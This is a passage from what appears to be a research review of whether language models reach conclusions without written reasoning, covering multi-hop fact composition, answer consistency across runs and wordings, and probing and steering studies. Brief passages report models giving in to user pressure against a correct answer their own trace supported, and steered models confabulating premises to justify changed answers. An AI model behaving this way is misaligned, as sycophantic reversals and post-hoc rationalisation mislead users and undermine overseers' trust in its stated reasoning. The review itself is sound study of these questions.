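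These figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4o. Detkov and colleagues removed chains that had a shortcut in Wikidata, such as a direct link between the first and last items, but they did not check whether the first and last items of the remaining chains appeared together in training text. Some of the 37% to 64% may therefore come from shortcuts. Their test also mixes different kinds of links.

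In their other condition, the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains. All three models then combined two facts 100% of the time and three facts at least 94% of the time. This may explain much of a reasoning trace's effect, since a trace also puts facts into the context. Longer chains are hard even when the prompt states every fact. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% with three facts to 81%, 58% and 29% with four, five and six. A trace has a further advantage on these longer chains because it can record each intermediate conclusion as well as the facts.

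Models have to learn even this easier skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models pretrained on up to a trillion tokens by asking for a birth year that required following one link in the text they were given. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Only the largest transformers (the standard network design for language models), with 8 billion weights, did noticeably better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first. The models that Detkov and colleagues tested presumably had much more training in this skill.

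### Teaching models new facts

With real facts, there is always some doubt about what was in a model's training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing facts and teaching them to models. In one of their 693 chains of facts, a character called Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The combined question is which city Russ's spouse was born in.

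The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) four finished models on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, answered both with and without a reasoning trace, as examples of how to answer such questions. For the other 243, the training data included only the two separate facts, and the researchers used the combined question as the test.

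The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, but they answered the combined questions well only with a reasoning trace and did no better than chance without one. In the two open models, where the researchers could inspect the probabilities, the correct city was about as probable without a trace as a city taken at random from the other answers.

A second experiment, in which the invented facts connected fictional people to real things, had a different outcome. For example, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model could already have learned from ordinary text that Martin Odersky created Scala. When asked directly who created Nadia's favourite language, or similar questions, it was right about 20% of the time. It recalled the real facts only about 65% of the time, so it combined the two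 facts in roughly three in ten of the cases where it could have. Because Nadia is fictional, the model cannot have memorised her connection to Odersky from a document in its original training.

The model could also combine two new facts if they had appeared in the same training document or if both were in the prompt. In all of these settings, the model can state each premise when asked, but its ability to state the conclusion without chain-of-thought depends on how it acquired the premises.

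Russ and Hay are a very clear case in support of context-bound closure, but Nadia is an equally clear counterexample, at least for the questions the model got right. A defender of the thesis would have to restrict it to particular kinds of conclusions and say which kinds.

### Why writing down the link helps

One explanation for the gap between direct and step-by-step answers is that training text rarely puts certain related facts together. A page about France usually gives its capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages about France describe the climate of its capital. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) use this example in *Why think step by step?* and prove that training on such "local" text can produce a gap.

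Their proof concerns a chain of variables $Y_1, Y_2, \dots, Y_N$, each of which depends only on the one before it and takes a value from a finite set $\mathcal{X}$. The learner sees only neighbouring pairs. It picks the distribution $q$ that minimizes

$$R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q).$$

The first term, the cross-entropy between the training distribution $p$ and $q$, penalizes $q$ for giving low probability to what appears in training. The second term replaces $p$ with $u$, the uniform distribution over all possible sequences, and so pulls $q$ towards giving every value equal probability.

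For neighbouring variables, both terms apply, and the learned probability falls between the true and uniform probabilities. Variables further apart never occur together in training, so only the second term applies, and the learner's direct estimate is the uniform probability, $1/|\mathcal{X}|$.

Suppose the learner instead works through the variables in between. Its estimate is then a mixture $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)/|\mathcal{X}|$, where $p$ now stands for the true conditional probability and $\lambda$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The squared error is

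$$\left(\lambda p + \frac{1-\lambda}{|\mathcal{X}|} - p\right)^2 = (1-\lambda)^2\left(p - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\right)^2.$$

The last factor is the squared error of the direct estimate, and $(1-\lambda)^2$ is less than 1, so the step-by-step estimate is more accurate than the direct one whenever the true probability differs from an even guess. For example, if there are two possible values, and $p = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the direct estimate is 0.5 and the step-by-step estimate is 0.82.

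Prystawski and colleagues also trained transformers on samples from random networks of 100 variables. Intermediate steps improved the estimates only when each training sample came from a small neighbourhood of the network.

The proof shows how reasoning can help without supplying new information. It doesn't show that a language model can't reach the conclusion without reasoning, because the learner in the theorem can choose any distribution, and nothing leads it to generalize from the pairs it has seen to those it hasn't. Real networks sometimes do generalize this way, as Llama did with Nadia and Odersky.

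When it does so may depend on what else it saw in training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, while for the other group it gave only separate facts. The researchers tried nine ways of presenting the additional training text.

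For people in the first group, the best mixture gave 76% accuracy on combined questions that the model had not seen in fine-tuning. For the second group, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% with every mixture, even when the model had learned 97% of the separate facts. Accuracy on questions that needed three facts also stayed at 1% or 2% for both groups. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model needs prior exposure to combinations, and that it learns associations about particular people from them rather than a general ability to combine facts.

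That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the result for Nadia, who had never appeared in a combination of any kind. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) might explain both results. In that study, an eight-layer transformer was trained on invented symbolic facts, some used in combined questions and others presented only on their own. The model could later answer new combined questions if the second fact had appeared in combined training questions, sometimes even when the first had not. It failed when the second fact had only appeared alone.

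Nadia's love of Scala was new, but Llama's training data probably included facts about Scala's creator in many contexts where the model had to use them. In the Russ and Hay chains, both facts were new. Karmim and colleagues never mixed their two groups, so both facts in their failed questions were about people the model had only seen in isolation. All three results would fit if prior use matters mainly for the second fact. This explanation is speculative, because the two studies with controlled exposure used small models and Balesni and colleagues did not explain the difference.

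Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to what different layers of the model learn to do. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers in a fixed order. In a combined question about Russ, the lower layers have to identify the linking item, Hay, and the upper layers have to get from Hay to Showing. In the failing cases, the lower layers did identify the linking item. But when the model learned the second fact separately, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into output, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact.

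*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* contains a similar hypothesis. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal form of the name that works for one purpose may not work for the other. Writing "Hay" down avoids this problem because the model then processes the name as ordinary input, starting from the first layer.

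Accuracy stayed at chance even when Balesni and colleagues trained the two kinds of facts into different layers, with the marriage before the birthplace. This counts against the simpler explanation that the model stores the facts in the wrong order. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy should be about 50% even without this training.

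Zhang and colleagues changed the network so that the model could answer combined questions it had previously failed. They made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the text through the network twice. On the second pass, the layers that had learned the separate facts could apply them to the linking item. A written trace seems to achieve much the same thing with an unmodified network, by sending the intermediate result through all the layers again.

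### Knowledge that a trace leaves unused

In the two-hop experiments, the question makes it fairly obvious which facts the trace should contain. When this is less obvious, turning on thinking may not help. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source described a sound method and sometimes added a statistic that could not be right. In one version, a survey of 2,400 accounts produced a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, which is dozens of times too narrow.

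They measured how far the model moved towards this source with

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the source's number and $c$ is the average of the other sources. A value of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it adopted the source's number.

Four of the models, three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, could run with thinking on or off. Pradhan and Goley report that when the source stood alone against the rest, impossible statistics moved the estimate as much as valid ones, to within 0.03, for every model in both modes. Their figures are not entirely consistent, since another comparison has Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.64 with impossible statistics and 0.72 with valid ones. Thinking did change other results, such as the effect of describing a sound method, which roughly doubled for Qwen, from 0.11 to 0.24.

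Sometimes the model made the relevant observation in its reasoning but did not act on it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a source's interval was "extraordinarily narrow", then called that source "the most methodologically rigorous" and adopted its number.

The results pool three subjects and look rather different when separated by subject. The table below is for Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on. The first column of figures shows how often the model identified the specific flaw when asked to review the claim by itself. The other columns show the source's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, averaged over different patterns of agreement among them.

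| Subject | Flaw found in isolation | Share with no statistics | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising returns | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

Pradhan and Goley argue that an impossible statistic should count for no more than no statistic. On customer retention, Opus met that standard. On advertising, it rarely spotted the flaw even in isolation, so it may not have known enough. The convincing case is disease prevalence, where Opus nearly always recognised the flaw when asked to look for one, but in the chat the impossible figure made the source more influential than a valid figure did. The contrast is a little unfair to Opus, because it was invited to criticise in the isolated prompt but was only asked for an estimate in the chat.

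This limits the claim of context-bound closure even within a single context. Dietrich and colleagues define the result of reasoning as what a person believes once applying their rules produces no new beliefs. A real trace stops long before that point. The model can accept a consequence that the trace works out and uses, but still fail to reach other consequences of what it knows in the same conversation.

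### Agreement, effort and disbelief

None of these experiments measures whether a conclusion carries over from one context to another, because the direct and reasoned answers come from separate contexts. The level of agreement would show how consistently the model's weights lead to the same conclusion with and without reasoning.

The comparison also assumes that a model doesn't reason when thinking is off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that it often does. They gave three Qwen3 models mathematics and science problems with thinking off, and another model classified 92% to 100% of the replies as containing reasoning in the visible answer. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the 8B model's replies with thinking off averaged about 4,000 tokens, and some included signs of reconsidering, such as "Wait". With thinking on, the average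 was about 11,400 tokens, and accuracy rose from 24% to 63%.

A leak of this kind makes the two modes look more alike than they are, so the real gap on such problems is probably larger than the measured one. It matters less for trivia, which usually takes less reasoning, although the TriviaQA comparison allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens in both modes. The strict two-hop tests largely avoid the leak because Yang and colleagues discarded replies that mentioned the intermediate step, and Balesni and colleagues told their models to give only the answer.

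A wrong direct answer is weak evidence that a model would reject the conclusion it reaches by reasoning. Someone given one second to multiply 37 by 43 may well answer incorrectly because they haven't had time to work it out, not because they disbelieve that the product is 1,591. Similarly, a model that must answer immediately has only one pass through its layers before it begins its answer, which may not be enough to combine two facts.

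Defining context-bound closure in terms of credence avoids part of this problem, because the definition requires only that the model does not accept the conclusion before reasoning, whatever the cause. But most of these experiments use open-ended questions, whereas credence depends on how the model responds to "Is it the case that $p$?" A model might fail to produce "radon" and still say yes when asked whether the element is radon, just as people can recognise names they can't recall.

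Limited evidence suggests that recognition can also fail. Detkov and colleagues gave models a network of 50 to 60 labelled points as a list of connections, again with reasoning off. The models were right 93% to 100% of the time when asked whether one point was exactly one step from another, but 49% to 56% of the time at three steps, which is about what guessing would achieve. These were arbitrary connections in the prompt rather than facts in the weights, so the result may not apply to Tesla and radon. A direct test would ask yes-or-no questions about conclusions whose premises the model accepts, using the same weights with reasoning on and off, and would repeat each run often enough to separate the effect of reasoning from ordinary variation.

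## Experiments that repeat the reasoning and reword the question

Researchers test whether a model reaches the same conclusion again by asking it the same question in many separate sessions, letting it reason each time, and comparing the answers. Some also reword the question.

### Running the same question again

*Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) collected 16 reasoned answers to each of 1,000 test questions without changing the procedure or settings. All 16 answers agreed on 457 questions. On 90, the most common answer led the runner-up by at most two votes. The most common answer was fairly stable even when individual answers varied. Among the 201 questions where it led by six votes or fewer, adding another 16 answers changed it on only 33.

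Studies with fewer runs report higher agreement. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged three times whether replies to online posts were persuasive. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict all three times on 89.8% of the items, while MiniMax-M2.5, the least stable model, did so on 58.5%. *Unsatz* (2026) gave models simulated problems in scientific discovery, with different random noise each time. DeepSeek had the same outcome in all three attempts on 66 of the 80 problems, and Gemini did on 68.

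These figures depend heavily on the number of runs. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to each question 95% of the time. Three runs would all produce that answer with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$, and sixteen runs with probability $0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$. Agreement of 90% over three runs and 46% over sixteen could therefore come from about equally reliable models.

Real models are not equally reliable on every question. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks five times with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The median task's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 across repeats, compared with 0.350 for the tasks whose results varied. Agents passed 24 tasks at least once, but passed only 12 of them every time.

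*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions that people find trivial, such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when your boat needs repair. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on was right in 80.3% of runs, but it was right in every run on only 74.0% of the questions. For GPT-4o Mini, the figures were 39.7% and 24.0%. Tang describes ten runs per question but also reports 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs, and the published percentages fit three. If there were three runs, Opus gave both right and wrong answers to between 10 and 19 questions.

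Such variation can persist even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely token instead of choosing with some randomness. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran each of their set-ups 30 times. In the set-ups where they compared temperatures, which were only some of the total, scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7. Commercial services rarely guarantee that two identical requests go through exactly the same computation, and a tiny numerical difference can change one early token and therefore the rest of the reasoning. A new session thus starts from nearly the same probabilities as the last one, but not always identical ones.

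Potatmitis and colleagues also break down the variance in scores across 12 models and attribute 0.6% of it to repetition. This figure counts only shifts that affect all the questions in a run together, so it doesn't show that individual answers are stable. If a model gets one question right in the first run and wrong in the second, and does the reverse on another question, its total score stays the same. Such changes seem to fall into the 26.7% of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

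### One belief behind sixteen answers

Counting matching answers works for questions like the one about Tesla, where the answer is either "radon" or something else. Other conclusions are matters of degree. A model that puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30% could sensibly recommend a cheap test and refuse an even bet on the disease, without any change in its estimate. Smolin and Wilder therefore infer a degree of belief from a model's answers to several different prompts, then check how well that inferred belief predicts its answers to other prompts.

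They use three domains, each with an unknown that is either true or false:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a profile from a US national health survey;
- whether a certain player is secretly a werewolf, given the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify hidden enemies;
- whether one condition of a social science experiment produced a higher average result than another.

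Each domain has 500 cases, and each case has 16 prompts. Three prompts ask for the probability that the unknown is true, given as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. The other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Every prompt tells the model to write its reasoning before answering, so the 16 answers to a case come from 16 separate reasoning traces.

Twelve of the decision prompts present the same four choices in three ways. The first version gives a rule, which is to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least a third. In the second, missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offers a bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one if not. Someone who wants the best average result should say yes in all three versions whenever the probability is above a third.

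The statistical model gives each case a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as the language model's degree of belief. For a decision prompt $j$, the probability of answering yes ($a_j = 1$) depends on $z$ as follows:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z)}{1 - \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1 - z}.$$

$\beta_j$ is always positive, so a stronger belief makes a yes more likely. A larger $\beta_j$ makes the switch from no to yes sharper, and $\alpha_j$ shifts the value of $z$ at which the switch happens. For example, with $\alpha_j = 1.39$ and $\beta_j = 2$, the language model answers yes 20% of the time if $z$ is 0.2, half the time if $z$ is one third, and 80% of the time if $z$ is 0.5. When a prompt asks for a probability, the statistical model assumes that the reported number scatters around $z$.

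The constants belong to the prompt and are the same for every patient or game. Only $z$ differs between cases, so it has to account for everything that the 16 answers to a case have in common. Smolin and Wilder estimate the constants from one set of cases. In new cases, they infer $z$ from the three likelihood reports and use it to predict the 13 decisions, or infer it from the decisions and predict the reports.

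This worked well for highly capable models. Given two cases with different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the reported probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, which also tended to require a higher degree of belief to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent decision in another form. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed threshold in every form.

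Separate instances of a strong model tend to reach similar degrees of belief about the same case, even when the prompts ask for different things. Because each answer has its own reasoning trace, this is good evidence that the model derives its conclusion again each time.

However, both measures compare cases with each other, so a model can do well by consistently rating an elderly patient with diabetes as higher risk than a healthy young one. Its estimate for any one patient could still vary a lot between traces, and the main experiment does not show how much.

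### Branching from the same trace

Smolin and Wilder adapted a method from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) to measure this variation. Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is a poor guide to what drives a model's answer, because the model could have written many others for the same prompt. They cut a trace at a chosen sentence and have the model continue it many times, often 100. Comparing the results with and without the sentence shows how much it affects the final answer. Models sometimes restate an idea after it is removed, so the method also counts how many times researchers have to intervene before the idea stops reappearing.

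Smolin and Wilder tested two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each domain. They asked each model to reason about how likely the unknown was to be true without giving a number, and sampled five reasoning traces per case. They then put each trace back into the context, asked for a probability, and sampled five separate answers. This gave 25 answers per case, or 750 for each model in each domain.

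If the trace had no influence, two answers that followed the same trace would be no more alike than two that followed different ones. If the trace settled the matter, all five answers after it would be the same. The share of variance due to the trace places the result between these extremes:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{variance between traces}}{\text{variance between traces} + \text{variance within traces}}.$$

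Here is an invented example with three traces about one patient and three answers after each.

| Emphasis of the trace | Reported probabilities of disease | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mixed signs | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The patient's age | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.40 |

The three averages lie 0.10, 0 and 0.10 from the overall average of 0.30, so the variance between traces is $(0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3 = 0.0067$. The answers in each row differ from their own average by the same amounts, so the variance within traces is also 0.0067, and the share of the total variance that lies between traces is 0.5. If the rule is to screen when the probability is one third or higher, the model never recommends screening after the first trace but does so two times out of three after the last.

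This calculation overstates the effect of the traces because averages of only three answers would differ somewhat by chance. Smolin and Wilder report an intraclass correlation, which normally corrects for this. In the example, the correction lowers the share to 0.4. With five traces and five answers after each, the uncorrected share would average about 0.17 even if the traces had no effect.

In the actual experiment, the traces typically accounted for about half of the variance. Because the model sampled them at random from the same starting text, the traces, rather than the patient or the question, caused the systematic differences in belief between branches. The other half of the variance arises after the trace, probably in part because the prompt for a probability also asks the model to reason first, which gives it another chance to reach a different conclusion.

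However, this share doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. It could be 0.5 for a patient whose 25 answers ran from 4% to 6% or for one whose answers ran from 10% to 90%. Only in the second case would it make sense to say that instances of the model disagree about the patient.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 traces per case and asked all 16 questions after each. They inferred the degree of belief from the answers after one trace, then predicted answers that followed either the same trace or a different trace about the same case. Predictions were generally better for the same trace, sometimes substantially. But evidence from a different trace was usually still useful, so observing one instance can help predict how others will answer.

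That agreement may come from shared weights, but both instances also read the same patient profile. A different model that read the profile might have predicted the answers nearly as well. The experiment did not test this, so it does not show how much of the agreement comes from the model and how much from the profile.

Another limit is that neither model is among the strongest now available, and the main experiment suggests that stronger models are more coherent. The unknowns are also all binary, and unlike the Tesla question, they call for judgement under uncertainty. Smolin and Wilder compare parallel branches but never test a later session, so it is an inference that an isolated later session would behave like a branch with a different trace. They conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the model's. In a blog post, Wilder leaves open whether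 the believer is the model, the model with its instructions, or the whole conversation.

### When the trace states its conclusion

The traces in the branching experiment did not have to commit to a number. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) found that a trace has a much stronger effect when it ends with a definite answer. They inserted traces from each of seven open reasoning models into the contexts of the others. Most of the questions were about whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and they often disagreed.

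Models continued from reasoning traces to give answers, and each pairing of trace source and answering model received an accuracy score. The trace source explained about 99% of the variance in these scores, and the answering model explained almost none. Another measure compared the answering model's probabilities for all the possible answers with the proportions of people who chose them. On this measure, the answering model explained between 68% and 83% of the variance, depending on the dataset.

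So the trace largely determined the top answer, while the weights had more influence on how the model divided its remaining confidence. Two models that continue from the same trace may both conclude that one sentence follows from the other, but one may be much less certain.

Part of this is probably repetition. Chen and colleagues also divided the traces into ten segments and asked for an answer after each. In one of the three datasets, the trace explained 38% of the variance in accuracy after eight segments, 65% after nine and 99.5% after all ten. The end of a trace often states the answer, and a model can repeat it without following the argument. The practical effect for a user is the same, but repetition is weaker evidence that the model's answer depends on the reasoning itself.

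### Rewording the question

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models each multiple-choice question in six wordings. On average, the models chose the same answer every time for about 70% to 85% of the questions. They had to pick from a fixed set of options, which limited how far their answers could diverge.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let models answer freely. They had GPT-4.1-mini write new wordings of each question, discarded those too close to the original, and used two automatic checks to make sure the meaning hadn't changed. Human judges agreed with these checks on 92% to 98% of the pairs they reviewed. The researchers tested 13 models and ran the Qwen3 family with and without thinking.

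The table gives results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Each figure is a percentage of questions, and "every wording" includes the original.

| Qwen3 model | Original wording, thinking off | Every wording, thinking off | Original wording, thinking on | Every wording, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 20.4 | 8.5 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| 1.7B | 16.9 | 7.0 | 53.1 | 34.1 |
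| 4B | 35.7 | 16.9 | 67.5 | 48.3 |
| 8B | 47.4 | 31.9 | 72.9 | 61.5 |
| 14B | 62.6 | 41.2 | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| 32B | 65.2 | 44.1 | 81.8 | 69.8 |

In every model except the smallest, thinking greatly increased the share of questions that the model got right in every wording. Higher accuracy explains only part of the gain. When the 32B model answered the original wording correctly, it also answered all the others correctly about 68% of the time without thinking and 85% of the time with it, so even with thinking, roughly one in seven of its correct answers depended on the wording.

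Thinking did not help on SimpleQA, a collection of short questions about obscure facts. The 32B model answered every wording correctly for 1.6% of the questions without thinking and 0.8% with it. These percentages are too small to support many conclusions, but the lack of improvement is consistent with the small gains on TriviaQA.

Two features of the study make the TruthfulQA gains less certain. The figures for the 32B model cover 388 questions with thinking off but only 275 with it on, so some of the difference may come from the choice of questions. Faghih and colleagues also used deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, and attributed all the variation to the wording. But results can vary at temperature 0 even when the wording stays the same, so they would also need to repeat identical questions to know how much of the variation the wording causes.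 With thinking on, a small change in wording may do little more than start a different reasoning trace.

Faghih and colleagues suggest that a model has the relevant knowledge if it answers at least one wording of a question correctly, since a lucky guess is unlikely when the answer could be almost anything. To bring out this knowledge, they had models write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. On SimpleQA, this raised the number of correct answers for six of seven models, but it often greatly increased the number of wrong answers too. Qwen3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. The model mostly became more willing to answer, so the small gain is poor evidence that the paraphrases uncovered hidden knowledge.

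Moral verdicts look more stable. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five recent models ten scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave both wordings the same verdict in at least nine of the ten scenarios, whether thinking was on or off, so thinking could hardly have made the models more consistent. Average thinking length also ranged widely, from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Across three samples of the same prompt, the verdict varied on at most 7 of 100 scenarios, so a single mismatched pair could easily be chance.

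*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that contextual details shifted the moral choices of GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B whether reasoning was on or off. Some such shifts may be justified because changing a scenario's details, unlike paraphrasing it, can make a moral difference.

### Similar reasoning with opposite answers

These consistency tests compare only final answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) also compared the reasoning. It gave eight models factual questions along with a document that contained a false answer, and presented the document in different ways. In one version, the context already included the model's earlier answer, and the user then mentioned finding a source with a different answer. In another, the prompt included an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might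 contain errors.

In 71 pairs of responses, about one in five of those compared, the same model accepted the false answer in one version and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured how similar the written reasoning was, with identical texts scoring 1. The average similarity was 0.784 for pairs with opposite answers, 0.817 for pairs with the same answer, and 0.140 for pairs about unrelated questions.

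One document falsely said that Tsutomu Seki was a politician. In both versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Seki was a Japanese amateur astronomer and guitar teacher, known for Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965. In one, it added that another Tsutomu Seki might have been a politician, and accepted the document's claim. In the other, it said that the claim did not match what it knew.

The measurements don't quite support Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that the argument in a trace is mostly a display of knowledge and reveals little about why the model decided as it did. The similarity measure responds strongly to shared subject matter, so two passages about the same astronomer will score as similar whatever they conclude. Removing the phrases about sources may also have removed the part of the reasoning that mattered, since the model was deciding whether to trust the document. In the Seki example, the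 possibility of a second person with the same name is a real difference in the argument, even though it takes up only one sentence.

GPT-4o was an exception in that when its answers differed, its reasoning clearly did too, with specific facts in one version and an admission of ignorance in the other. This finding rests on only 12 pairs, and the samples for most of the other models were too small to rule out a similar but weaker effect.

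Madur's moral scenarios show the opposite pattern: the answer stays the same and the stated reason changes. Each model had to name the ethical framework behind its verdict, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules). Depending on the model, turning thinking on changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios and changed the named framework in 9% to 19%. Much of the change in frameworks is probably due to chance, because the named framework also varied across identical repeats in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios.

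Checking whether a model's final answer matches the one its trace supports is a more direct test than measuring similarity. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) did this in conversations where users pressed a model to abandon a correct answer. When Qwen3-32B first gave in, its trace still supported the correct answer in 50% to 55% of cases on three of the test sets, and in 32% of cases on arithmetic problems, where the final answer is the last step of the calculation. So a model does not always assert the conclusion it has just reached, even in the same context. Context-bound closure assumes that reasoning to a conclusion leads the model to accept it. Whether that is true in these cases depends on whether the trace or the reply better indicates what the model accepts.

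## Measurements of when the answer forms inside the network

If a model's internal activity already favours radon before it writes any reasoning about the Tesla question, the trace will only spell out or defend that answer. The same question would produce the same activity in any new session, so the model would probably reach radon again without a trace, which would count against context-bound closure. If nothing favours radon until the model has written "86", the answer depends on that text and is lost when the text is removed.

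### Probes and steering

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as whether the model will answer yes. If the probe works on questions it was not fitted to, the activation contains that information in a simple form, though the model may not use it. In steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers to the activation while the model runs and check whether the answer changes.

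Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built both tools from the same two averages. Let $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ be the average activation just before the trace on questions that the model went on to answer yes, and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ the same for no. The difference gives a direction,

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The probe scores a new activation $x$ by how closely it points along $w$. Steering adds $\alpha w$ to $x$, where a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards yes and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards no.

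### Answers that come before the trace

Cox and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They used a probe to read the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the chain of thought. The AUC in the table is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other columns show how often a correct answer changed when they replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, or with an edited version that supported the opposite answer. Each range covers the five models.

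| Task | AUC before the trace | Changed with no trace | Changed with a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe's AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 model-task pairs. On anachronisms, the probe was almost perfect and the models rarely needed the trace, yet a misleading trace changed most of their answers. A model can therefore have an answer before it reasons and still change it when the text contradicts it. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly".

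Logical deduction has the lowest scores, and it is also the task where a trace improves accuracy most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out these answers during the trace. Their table gives some reason to doubt this, because three of the five models changed at most 2% of their answers when the trace was removed, even though their probes reached only about 0.7. These models could apparently produce the answer without the trace when the probe couldn't detect it reliably, so a low probe score is poor evidence that the answer is absent.

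In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), steering along $w$ changed the answer in over half of cases, more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. The comparison matters because a model disturbed enough to guess at random would also change about half its answers to yes-or-no questions. Steering in unrelated directions did level off around that rate. The difference was clearest in the larger models, whose answers changed less under unrelated steering.

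When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning trace often changed to fit it. Sometimes the model invented a premise, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new verdict on a sentence about him. In other cases, called non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Another model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit at a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

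The researchers classified a random sample of 200 traces twice. In the first pass, they labelled 108 as having both faults (false premises and an unsupported conclusion), 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. The combination became more common as steering grew stronger, so some of these traces probably reflect damaged reasoning rather than a defence of a chosen answer.

Non-entailment suggests that the answer can change without the written argument causing the change. However, Cox and colleagues steered at every token after the prompt, including the final answer, so the steering may have changed the model's "yes" or "no" directly. They acknowledge this and don't claim to have changed an answer the model had committed to before the chain of thought.

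Those five models had no special training to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probes did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models determine more of the answer during the trace.

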